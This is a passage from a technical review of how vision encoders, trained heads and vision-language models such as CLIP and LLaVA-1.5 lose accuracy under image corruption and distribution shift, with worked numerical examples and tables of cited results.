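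The first column shows that a model can recognize distorted images without having trained on that type of distortion. Guessing among 16 classes gives about 6%, and the model scored far above that on every distortion before it had trained on any of them. The best of the 58 models also clearly beat the best of 19 human participants on three of the six distortions: stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. Something more general than familiarity with a distortion therefore helps. It could be broader data, but it could equally be model size, architecture or the later training on ImageNet, because the models differ in all of these.

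### Larger and cleaner datasets

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) is one of the widest comparisons, covering 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 models without language pretraining. It groups ImageNet photographs by ten natural factors, such as an unusual colour or a small object. Relative to their overall accuracy, zero-shot CLIP models did better than the others on six factors and worse on two, pose and partial view. The relationship between accuracy on a factor and overall accuracy varied with the source of the CLIP models' training data, and no source was best on every factor. Fine-tuning on ImageNet also changed this relationship, but did not help on every factor.

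The corruption tests used versions of blur, fog and flash that account for scene depth, so that fog thickens with distance. These tests covered only CLIP models, so the results show the effect of the choice of pretraining data but not whether CLIP beats ordinary classifiers. The table lists six models with the same encoder, ViT-B/16. The second column averages accuracy on ImageNet and six natural shifts, and the third gives accuracy at corruption severity 5. The last column gives the drop from the second to the third on the probit scale, calculated from the rounded accuracies.

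| Pretraining data | Accuracy without corruption | Accuracy with corruption | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-L, unfiltered | 43% | 19% | 0.70 |
| CommonPool-L, filtered by a CLIP model | 53% | 26% | 0.72 |
| LAION-400M | 61% | 32% | 0.75 |
| LAION-2B | 64% | 34% | 0.77 |
| MetaCLIP-400M, curated | 67% | 35% | 0.83 |
| DFN-2B, filtered by a trained network | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |

Filtering the data raised accuracy under corruption by several points, which Tu and colleagues count as a gain in robustness. But it also raised accuracy without corruption, and the fall in z stayed between 0.70 and 0.83. For six models with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, the fall was between 0.76 and 0.83. Most of the gain under corruption therefore came with a general gain in accuracy. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs had the same effect on a smaller scale. All twelve models were trained on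 large web collections, so we can't tell from this comparison what would happen with a narrow dataset such as ImageNet.

Results are similar for low-resolution images. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) shrank images to as little as 16 × 16 pixels, enlarged them again and tested 66 encoders from ten families of contrastive and related models on 15 datasets. The number of training pairs correlated only weakly with the share of accuracy kept. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than several models trained on 2 billion or fewer, and models trained on DataComp-1B usually did better than those trained on the larger LAION-2B. Larger encoders kept more of their accuracy, so some of the stability attributed to data may come from network size.

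Tests in specialised settings also make the quantity of training data an unlikely explanation. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose plausible corruptions for six domains, including medical scans, road traffic and satellite images. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, was the most robust overall, and ALIGN, trained on over a billion, was the least. The ranking does not isolate the effect of the data, because ALIGN uses a convolutional encoder and the most robust CLIP version uses a transformer.

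### The limit of an explanation from data

Pretraining data remain a plausible reason for the difference between S2P and LLaVA-1.5, whose encoders were trained on very different datasets. They cannot explain why LLaVA-1.5's written answers lost less accuracy than the encoder probe in Chandhok and colleagues' tests, because both used the same CLIP encoder. That difference must come from what follows the encoder, which is a trained head in the probe and a language model in LLaVA-1.5.

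## Why can a small trained head be fragile?

A small head fitted to clean images can put large weights on features that corruption changes, which may be why Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probe lost more accuracy than LLaVA-1.5's written answers.

### How a shift in the features changes the answer

A head that classifies images as "dog" or "no dog" outputs "dog" when the score s = w·z + b is positive, where z is the image's features. As with S2P, a corruption that changes z to z + d flips the answer when w·d has the opposite sign to s and its magnitude exceeds the margin |s|.

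The change d differs from image to image, but part of it may be the same for all of them. This part is the shared shift d̄. Its effect on the score is

w·(z + d̄) + b = w·z + (b + w·d̄),

so it acts exactly like a wrong offset b. Every score moves by the same amount, the images keep their order, and subtracting d̄ from the features restores every answer. The rest of d is particular to each image, and no single subtraction can remove it.

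Suppose an encoder outputs two features, shape and texture. A typical dog photograph has z = (1, 1), a typical photograph without a dog has z = (−1, −1), and the head has weights w = (1, 2) and offset b = 0. The dog photograph scores 1 + 2 = 3. Blur then shifts every image's features by (0, −1.8), lowering texture. The dog photograph now has features (1, −0.8) and scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the head classifies it as "no dog" even though its shape feature has not changed. Subtracting the shift brings the score back to 3.

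The blur lowers the score of the photograph without a dog from −3 to −6.6, and the classification stays correct, so the blur causes missed dogs but no false alarms. A head with weights (2, 1) also scores the sharp dog photograph 3, but it scores the blurred one 1.2 and still classifies it correctly.

To subtract the shift, we first have to estimate it, usually by taking the average features of the corrupted images minus those of clean images. This works only if both sets contain the same mix of classes. If half of the clean images but all of the blurred images showed dogs, the estimate would be (1, −0.8). Subtracting it would move the average blurred dog to (0, 0), where the score is zero.

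### Why clean images lead to such weights

The weights (1, 2) are what clean training data can easily produce. If the features in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread and do not correlate, the most accurate linear head has the weights

w_j = (distance between the class means on feature j) / (variance of feature j within a class).

In the example, the class means are 2 apart on both features. If shape has a variance of 2 and texture a variance of 1, the weights are 2/2 = 1 for shape and 2/1 = 2 for texture. Texture gets the larger weight because it separates the classes more cleanly. The formula has no term for how far a feature moves under blur, and sharp training images provide no information about it.

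| Head | Accuracy, sharp | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (1, 2), fitted to sharp images | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| The same head, with the shared shift subtracted from blurred images | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Weights (2, 1), more weight on shape | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The head that puts more weight on shape is less accurate on sharp images but more accurate on blurred ones, so someone who compared the two heads only on sharp images would choose the fragile one.

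Real networks may also favour texture because of simplicity bias, which Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) discuss in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. This is the tendency of networks to rely on simple features, such as textures and backgrounds, even when more complex features predict the label just as well.

A small trained head can be fragile even when it is highly accurate on familiar images. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained linear heads on 15 frozen encoders to sort white blood cells into five types. They trained on images from one source and tested on three datasets made with other microscopes, scanners and laboratory procedures, which is a natural shift. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each cell type and averages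 over the types. All 15 heads scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from the training source, but their scores fell by 34% to 72% on the other datasets.

DinoBloom-L, the best encoder on the source data, ranked tenth on the dataset with the largest shift, scoring 0.552 against 0.704 for the top encoder, RedDino. The heads also became overconfident, and their average calibration error, the gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35.

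Sharma and Tapadiva found that the main measurable change was in the feature averages, as in the two-feature example. But re-centring and rescaling the features with statistics balanced across cell types raised macro-F1 by only about 0.06 on average, compared with a loss of about 0.5. A shared shift therefore explains at most a small part of the loss for blood cells.

### Heads that miss usable features

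To find out whether a head is at fault, researchers can keep the encoder frozen and fit a new head to shifted images. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call the gain in accuracy the linear head bias:

bias = accuracy with a head fitted to shifted images − accuracy with a head fitted to the original images,

with both accuracies measured on shifted images.

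In one test by Shi and colleagues, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training images, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane. In the shifted images, the pairs were random and the task was to name the vehicle, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained encoders in three ways: with class labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same image (self-supervised learning), and by reconstructing the input (autoencoders). The second column below is the refitted accuracy minus the bias.

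| Encoder training | Head fitted to original images | Head refitted to shifted images | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 points |
| Autoencoder | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 points |
| Class labels | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 points |

The self-supervised encoders had kept the information about the vehicle, but the original head relied on the digit, which was easier to distinguish and had always predicted the right answer. Refitting the head did not help the encoders trained with labels, because they had kept hardly any information about the vehicle.

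The bias also appears in realistic data. On tissue scans from hospitals that had not supplied training images, it was 31.7 points for autoencoders, 8.8 for self-supervised encoders and 7.4 for encoders trained with labels. These figures may overstate how much the original head was at fault, because the refitted head was trained on labelled scans from the new hospital and could adapt to anything specific to that hospital. The experiments cover natural shifts and artificial pairings, not blur or noise.

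A trained head can also lose more accuracy than a classifier made from text. *Prompt Generation Networks for Input-Space Adaptation of Frozen Vision Transformers* (Loedeman, Stol and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a frozen CLIP encoder to ImageNet. The first trains an ordinary linear layer as the head. The second trains a small network that chooses extra input vectors, called prompts, for each image, and uses CLIP's text vectors for the class names as the head.

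| Test images | Linear layer | Prompts and text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 38.1% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a classifier got wrong) | 10.6% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 36.1% | 36.5% |

The two methods are about equally accurate on clean images, but the linear layer is 24 points worse on renditions and almost the same on sketches. Loedeman and colleagues also report 1.0% for the linear layer on ImageNetV2, the newly collected photographs. This is probably an error, since most ImageNet classifiers lose only about 12 points there. The comparison does not isolate the head, because the prompts also change what the encoder computes. It also covers only natural shifts.

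### Damage without a trained head

Corruption also harms CLIP when text vectors replace the trained head. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured what happens to CLIP's image vectors. They compute the average vector z̄_c of each of the C classes, the average z̄ of all images, and the variance between classes:

V = (1/C) Σ_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖².

On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a set of small images in 100 classes, V and zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across 76 settings (15 corruption types at five severities, plus the clean images). The variance within classes also fell as severity rose, so all the vectors moved closer together, which agrees with the loss of uniformity that Adachi and colleagues measured.

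Bao and colleagues explain this variance collapse with a simplified model of two classes. An image vector has a class signal of squared length M, an irrelevant part of squared length R (such as the background), and two parts that grow with the severity t: a shared shift of squared length t²D and random noise of squared length t²N. CLIP scales every vector to length one, so the variance between classes becomes

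V = M / (M + R + t²D + t²N).

With M = R = N = 1 and D = 4, V falls from 1/2 on clean images to 1/7 at t = 1. The class signal is as strong as before but makes up a smaller share of the vector.

Shrinking the vectors would not by itself cause errors, because dividing an image vector by a positive number doesn't change which text vector matches it best. Errors arise when the shared shift lies closer to some text vectors than to others, which raises the scores of those classes for every image, or when the random part outweighs the class signal. The 0.98 correlation between accuracy and variance is also partly due to severity, which lowers both. The method that gives *Mint* its name provides stronger evidence than this correlation. It adjusts only the encoder's normalisation layers to push the classes apart again, without labels, and it consistently improved CLIP's accuracy under corruption.

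These results support the idea of a shared shift, but they don't show that training a head on labels causes the fragility. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), which compares zero-shot CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers, doesn't support that explanation either. The CLIP models were more robust than the standard ones on natural shifts, but not on ImageNet-C. Their answers also generally changed more often across sequences of slightly altered frames. Replacing a trained head with text therefore seems to help mainly with natural shifts.

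### When full fine-tuning does worse than a small head

Training the whole network instead of only a small head often hurts accuracy under large natural shifts, which suggests that small heads are not the main weakness. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared a linear probe on a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning on ten natural shifts. It also tested fitting a linear head first and then fine-tuning everything.

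| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of images as in training | Average accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which were designed to closely match the original test sets. With a CLIP encoder trained further on ImageNet, the probe scored 70.6% on ImageNet-R and the fine-tuned model 52.4%. Loedeman and colleagues' linear layer scored only 38.1% on renditions, using a CLIP encoder with larger patches. A linear head on CLIP is therefore not always as fragile as their result suggests.

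Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning can cause this damage in a simplified model, a network with two linear layers. It computes f(x) = v·(Bx), where B is the encoder and v the head. For a training image x with correct output y, the gradient step for B is proportional to

(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ.

Each training step changes B only in the directions spanned by the training images. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training images, Bu keeps its pretrained value. But the head v changes, and it applies to every image.

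A small invented example shows the consequence. Each image has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder, B = (1, 1), already computes this sum, so the correct head is v = 1. All training images are multiples of (1, 0), so the training data contain no information about how x₂ affects the output.

A linear probe learns v = 1 and is correct on every image, including those where x₂ matters. Fine-tuning starts with an untrained head, say v = 0, and changes both v and b₁, the first weight of B. The gradients keep v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1. Training ends when the output for (1, 0) is correct, that is, when v·b₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The second weight of B is still 1, so the network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It fits the training images perfectly, but its response to x₂, which training never covered, is 21% too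 small.

The general proof rests on the same conflict. The encoder does not change outside the training directions, so the output there is right only if the head comes close to its correct value. The head starts far from that value, and a large change in the head comes with a large change in the features of the training images, which makes the output for those images wrong. In the small case, v reaches 1 only when b₁ is √2, and the network then gives 1.41 for (1, 0) instead of 1. Stopping early doesn't help, because v and b₁ are never both right at the same time.

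Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on shifted images that grows with the distance between the starting head and the correct one, which is why training the head first helps. In the small case, fine-tuning that starts from v = 1 changes nothing because the error on the training images is already zero.

Experiments with deep networks partly confirm the mechanism. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and the probe 67.1%. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images slightly more than those of shifted images, as predicted, by an average of 0.0188 compared with 0.0167. Training the head before fine-tuning reduced both figures to about 0.001.

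The result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With an older encoder whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower, fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe on the shifted animal photographs (71% vs. 66%).

Trivedi and colleagues tested artificial corruption, which Kumar and colleagues had not, and found that the advantage of the frozen encoder mostly disappeared. The table shows accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the 15 corruption types of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The DomainNet images are sketches, and the Living-17 images are animal photographs.

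| Dataset | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4 → 69.1 | 95.4 → 74.3 | 94.4 → 69.2 |
| DomainNet | 89.1 → 60.2 | 76.1 → 51.9 | 89.9 → 63.4 |
| Living-17 | 95.2 → 70.1 | 95.2 → 70.1 | 96.4 → 74.3 |

The probe lost between 22 and 29 points, and full fine-tuning lost no more than the probe on any of the three datasets. Fine-tuning ended with lower accuracy only on DomainNet, where it was already 13 points behind on clean images. Results varied more across datasets on a second set of ten unusual corruptions, where fine-tuning was 10 points ahead of the probe on CIFAR-10 and 33 points behind on DomainNet. These results probably differ from those on natural shifts because Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that features remain good on the shifted images, and corruption damages the features.

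### Three faults that look alike

A system with a small head can therefore lose accuracy for three reasons. The head may rely on the wrong features, fine-tuning may have damaged the encoder, or the encoder may never have produced features that remain useful under the shift. All three lower accuracy, but each needs a different fix.

| Fault | Example | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Self-supervised encoder, digits joined to vehicles | 51.3%, and 86.1% with a refitted head |
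| Encoder damaged by fine-tuning | CLIP on ImageNet-R | 52.4%, and 70.6% with the encoder left frozen |
| Encoder weak from the start | Encoder trained with labels, digits joined to vehicles | 50.7%, and 51.5% with a refitted head |

S2P's encoder stayed frozen, so its losses in the dark and under heavy noise have two possible causes. Either its head relies on scene scores that these corruptions change, or the 365 scores no longer contain enough information about the photograph.

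### LoRA and adapters

LoRA and adapters change more than a head but less than the whole network. An adapter is a small pair of layers inserted into a frozen network. It compresses the features, expands them again and adds the result to the original features. The evidence on whether LoRA and adapters preserve stability under corruption is contradictory, although both leave the pretrained weights intact.

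In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two medical segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways. The models outline an organ or lesion. Their score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area the two cover. The table shows the average drop in this score across five datasets under general corruptions such as noise, blur and compression.

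| Trained part | MedSAM | SAM-Med2D |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Encoder only | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Decoder only (the part that draws the outline) | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Adapter | not tested | 0.029 |
| LoRA | 0.025 | 0.051 |

Across both models and all corruptions, including medical ones, LoRA lost 0.048 and full fine-tuning lost 0.025. Cui and colleagues conclude that the training method largely determines robustness, but most of the gap comes from SAM-Med2D. On MedSAM, LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning under general corruptions on three of the five datasets, and its average loss was larger because of two sets of eye images.

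They also trained two medical vision-language models with LoRA to draw a box around a named structure. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3% for MedGemma and from 69.2% to 29.0% for its successor. Captioning performance, for which the models had no extra training, hardly changed. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning reduces robustness, but locating a structure precisely is probably a more delicate task than describing a picture. Models without task training were not always stable either. Gemini-2.5-flash lost 36 of its 67 points on medical questions, while the other four models lost fewer than 8.

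LoRA did much better in medical image classification. In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) trained three encoders on 12 datasets of clean images and tested them on randomly corrupted copies.

| Encoder | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | AdaptFormer (an adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.2 points lost | 7.7 | 14.8 |
| DINO | 6.1 | 7.1 | 19.9 |
| DINOv3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 29.9 |

Here LoRA is about as stable as full fine-tuning or slightly more so, and the adapter, AdaptFormer, is by far the least stable. In both benchmarks, the method that lost most under corruption also had the lowest or nearly lowest clean performance. In Cui and colleagues' tests, this was LoRA, which had the lowest clean score on all five datasets with both models. In Doerrich and colleagues' tests, it was AdaptFormer, which had the lowest clean accuracy with DINO and DINOv3 and was almost level with the lowest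 with CLIP. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each method suited its task and training settings more than how many weights it changed.

An older comparison, *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023), found only small differences between 11 ways of adapting a model that combines a CLIP encoder with a small language model. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, full fine-tuning kept 84.9% of its accuracy under the strongest image corruptions, LoRA 84.8% and a single adapter 85.8%. On another question set, methods kept between 82% and 91%, and two ways of using LoRA were near opposite ends of that range. No method was best on every task, and more trainable weights or more training data did not ensure more stability.

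Training that improves accuracy on clean images may also fail to improve it on corrupted ones. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) compares LoRA with VeRA, a variant that trains far fewer parameters. When both were trained on the same 16% of the labels, LoRA improved accuracy on clean video, notably on one surgical dataset, but VeRA had higher average accuracy on corrupted video. On another dataset, adding labels kept raising accuracy on clean video after accuracy on corrupted video had levelled off.

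### Training on corrupted copies

The simplest remedy for a fragile head is to add corrupted copies of the training images, with their original labels, to the training set. In the two-feature example, suppose that half of the training images are blurred. Blur shifts the texture feature by 1.8 in those images, which adds 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.81 to its variance within each class, raising it from 1 to 1.81. The weight on texture falls from 2 to 2/1.81 = 1.1, and the offset moves from 0 to about 1. The new head is right on 84.5% of sharp images and the same share of blurred ones. It is 4.5 points less accurate than the original head on sharp images and 14.5 points more accurate on blurred ones.

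Real heads can become more robust without performing worse on clean images. When Cozzolino and colleagues added resized and compressed copies to the training images for their linear head on CLIP, its AUC dropped less than half as much on processed images as before and did not drop on unprocessed ones.

But training on corrupted copies protects mainly against similar corruptions. If some other corruption raised the shape feature of every image by 1.8, the head trained on blurred copies would fall to 67% accuracy, while the head trained on sharp images would fall only to 83%. A partial alternative is to change the training examples without imitating any particular corruption. Trivedi and colleagues trained heads on examples with small changes chosen to make the head uncertain or to alter its output as much as possible, then fine-tuned the whole network. This somewhat improved robustness and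 accuracy under distribution shift.

Neither kind of training helps if the encoder has already lost the information, as CLIP largely does under heavy noise.

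## Does spreading the evidence over many image tokens help?

LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 image tokens, whereas a classifier head receives one vector, and the intact tokens may outweigh those that corruption has damaged. This can explain the stability of VLMs only if many tokens carry evidence for the same answer and corruption damages them in different ways.

### What averaging removes

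Suppose that each of n tokens gives a reading of the same quantity v, such as how private a photograph looks, and that corruption adds errors to each reading:

x_t = v + s + e_t.

The error s is the same for every token. The error e_t is specific to token t and varies around zero with standard deviation σ. If the errors e_t are independent, their average over n tokens has standard deviation σ/√n, which is σ/24 for 576 tokens. Averaging does not change s.

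Real errors are seldom independent, because neighbouring patches often show the same surface and the encoder's attention mixes information between them. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the standard deviation of the average is

σ √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

With r = 0.1, 576 tokens reduce the error only to 0.32σ, about as much as 10 independent tokens would.

Small classifiers can also average over image tokens. The encoder probe that Chandhok and colleagues compared with LLaVA-1.5 used the average of the encoder's tokens, so it already had this benefit. Averaging can help inside the encoder too: *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that attention in these networks often concentrates on a few tokens and changes under noise, and that averaging neighbouring tokens first makes it more stable. So to lose less accuracy than a probe, a VLM would need another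 advantage, such as giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the question.

### Where the evidence lies

In clean photographs, most of the evidence about an object is in the tokens that cover it. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced some image tokens with an average token computed from many other images and asked the models to list the objects in the picture.

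| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | InternVL3.5 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 83.3% |
| 48%, chosen at random | 54.8% | 81.7% |
| Those on the object (8% in LLaVA-1.5) | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| Those on the object and their neighbours | 11.3% | 23.7% |

The object covers about 46 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens on average. Replacing half of all tokens at random leaves about 23 of the object's tokens, which is nearly always enough. The evidence is therefore redundant within the object but largely absent elsewhere, so the n in the averaging formula is closer to 46 than to 576. Even if the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to σ/6.8 instead of σ/24.

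The order of the image tokens hardly matters for naming objects. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of them, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose slightly, to 62.4%. This is consistent with the model combining evidence regardless of its position, as averaging does.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, had obtained similar results with LLaVA-1.5. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, reversed between 51% and 87% of the model's correct identifications, depending on the form of the question. Replacing register tokens, a few unusually long vectors that may summarise the whole image, reversed at most 5%, so the evidence about small objects is not stored in them.

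Both studies probably overstate how concentrated the evidence is, because they kept only images in which the models stopped reporting the object once the researchers painted it out or covered it with noise. This excluded pictures in which the surroundings suggest the object, as a kitchen suggests an oven. But *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces the computation from image patches to the words of a caption, also finds that words for visible things depend on a small subset of image regions.

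Some tokens contribute nothing. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are nearly the same in every picture. Removing them raised the model's average score on several benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

A small share of the image tokens is often enough to answer general questions about images. *When Language Overrules* (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMBench. The model answered 73.4% correctly with all its image tokens, 72.6% with a well-chosen tenth of them, and 70.6% with a random quarter. Guessing would give about 27%.

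All of these tests used clean images. Redundancy on clean images may offer little protection against noise that affects every token, because corrupted tokens can add false evidence, while missing tokens only remove evidence.

### How corruption moves the tokens

Piórczyński and colleagues measured how corruption affects the tokens. They ran InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ovis2-4B on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of 765 multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, under the 15 standard corruption types at severity 5. All three models lost a good deal of accuracy.

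| | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62.5% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Average accuracy, 15 corruptions | 54.4% | 53.3% | 59.0% |
| Loss | 8.1 points | 12.3 points | 10.4 points |

To find out what such damage consists of, they recorded the features of the same image with and without corruption. Let δ_it be the change in token t of image i, with N images of T tokens each. Let μ be the average change over all tokens and images, μ_t the average at position t over all images, and m_i the average over the tokens of image i. The total squared change then splits exactly into four parts:

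Σ‖δ_it‖² = NT‖μ‖² + N Σ_t ‖μ_t − μ‖² + T Σ_i ‖m_i − μ‖² + Σ‖δ_it − μ_t − m_i + μ‖².

| Part | What it contains | After averaging each image's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The change common to all tokens in all images | Remains |
| Position | What is special to one place in the image, in every image | Cancels |
| Image | What is special to one image, at every place | Remains |
| Residual | What is special to one token of one image | Cancels |

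In all three models, the residual made up the large majority of the change at every layer examined. The global part was modest in the first layers and vanished in the deeper ones. It was largest for noise and reduced contrast, at up to 30% in an early layer. For JPEG compression, motion blur and elastic distortion, almost all of the change was residual. The changes in different images also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so no single direction accounts for the damage.

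Averaging the tokens of each image makes the global part the largest share of the remaining change at almost every layer. As an invented example, suppose that the average squared change per token is 100, of which 5 is global, 2 belongs to the position, 3 to the image and 90 to the residual. Averaging leaves only the global and image parts, 5 + 3 = 8, so the global share rises from 5% to 62.5%.

Corruption therefore damages tokens in different ways, and averaging removes most of that damage. The small change that remains is mostly a shift shared across the tokens.

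### A probe that is easy to repair and a VLM that is not

Piórczyński and colleagues then tested how much this shared shift affects each kind of readout. They averaged the tokens leaving each model's projector and trained a linear probe on clean images to recognise five types of scene, such as an open road or a night drive. Corruption lowered the probe's average accuracy across the three models from 94.5% to 57.6%. Always choosing the most common type would give 30.4%.

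They tried to undo the damage by matching statistics. For each feature, they replaced the corrupted value x with

x′ = μ_clean + (σ_clean / σ_corrupted)(x − μ_corrupted),

where the μs and σs are the feature's mean and standard deviation over many clean or corrupted images. This subtracts the shared shift and restores the feature's usual spread, and it needs no labels. The probe's accuracy rose to 84.0%, and it improved for every model under every corruption.

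The researchers applied the same kind of correction at the same point in the VLMs, but to every image token, and measured accuracy on RealWorldQA.

| Share of the lost accuracy that matching recovered | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the averaged tokens | 78% | 65% | 72% |
| VLM's answers | −4% | 4% | −1% |

The correction barely improved the VLMs' answers, and applying it at several layers of the encoder helped only slightly more. When the statistics came from the stream of test images, accuracy changed by +0.8, −1.7 and +1.6 points. A version that corrected each layer in proportion to its estimated damage gained 1.0 to 1.6 points. The main exception was reduced contrast, where the unweighted correction recovered 7.1 of InternVL3's 10.2 lost points and 9.4 of Ovis2's 12.4, which makes sense for a corruption that affects the whole image similarly. Matching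 the statistics did not help with JPEG compression or pixelation.

A better correction method would probably not change much. Piórczyński and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 images to turn each corrupted token into its clean version, using clean tokens that no system in use would have. On other images, the network recovered at most about a quarter of the loss. Its input was a single token, so repairing most of the damage evidently requires information from the rest of the image.

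These results count against the idea that having many tokens is enough to protect a VLM. If the language model simply averaged its tokens, the token-specific damage would cancel, as it does for the probe, and removing the shared shift would restore most of the accuracy. It does not, so the token-specific damage evidently reaches the answer.

Removing the shared shift didn't help the VLMs, so they seem largely insensitive to the change that hurts the probe most. This could explain why VLMs can be more stable than small trained classifiers. The probe lost 37 points before the correction and about 10.5 after it, while the VLMs lost 10.3 on average without it. On this reading, a VLM's advantage over an uncorrected probe comes less from having many tokens than from tolerating a shift that affects all of them.

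The comparison does not establish this, because the probe and the VLMs did different tasks. The probe identified the type of scene, which is visible across the whole frame, while a question put to a VLM may depend on one small sign whose details the noise has destroyed. Matching statistics cannot restore those details. The researchers also defined the five scene types by grouping the averaged features of the clean images, including the test images, which favours a probe on averaged features. Asking the VLMs to name the same five types would be a fairer test. The study covers three small models with related language models, one benchmark and only the highest severity.

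### Restoring part of the image

If a few good tokens could outweigh many bad ones, restoring a few should bring back most of the accuracy. Piórczyński and colleagues tested this under Gaussian noise by replacing a random share of the corrupted tokens at the encoder's last layer with tokens from the clean image. Restoring about a third of the tokens recovered half of the lost accuracy. When they instead restored some of the features in every token, recovering half took about 60% of the features.

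Choosing tokens by the size or variability of their clean features worked no better than choosing at random, but the researchers did not try choosing them according to what the question asks about. Since a model can no longer name an object once the object's tokens are replaced, restoring those tokens might recover more accuracy than restoring the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving every token part of the way from its corrupted to its clean value raised accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The damage also arises in more than one place. With one exception, restoring the output of any single attention or feed-forward component of an encoder recovered at most about half of the lost margin.

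Piórczyński and colleagues added an instruction to ignore artefacts and rely more on shape, size and position than on fine texture, but accuracy changed by half a point or less on average. The model's confidence was also a poor indicator of which answers the noise had made wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence fell from 68% on clean images to 59% under Gaussian noise.

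Another study of restored tokens suggests a more concentrated effect. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing, which measures how much of an effect returns when one internal value is restored. They ran a model on a clean image and on a noisy or blurred copy, then ran it on the copy again with one token at one layer of the vision encoder set to its clean value. The token's causal contribution is

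Γ = (score with the restored token − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

In five VLMs under blur, the most influential token had an average Γ between 0.32 and 0.80, so a single token could restore much of the lost score. A sixth model, SmolVLM, had a negative Γ in its only run. These figures are the highest among many combinations of token and layer, which biases them upwards. A token deep in the encoder also already contains information from other patches. The figures are therefore compatible with the finding that recovering half of the lost accuracy requires a third of the tokens.

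A token's influence had little relation to how much its patch overlapped the object in question. Kumar S and colleagues compared Γ with the overlap between each token's patch and a box drawn around the object. The correlation was 0.062 for CLIP and between −0.02 and 0.09 for the six VLMs under both kinds of corruption. They suggest that the models use distributed information from outside the object, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

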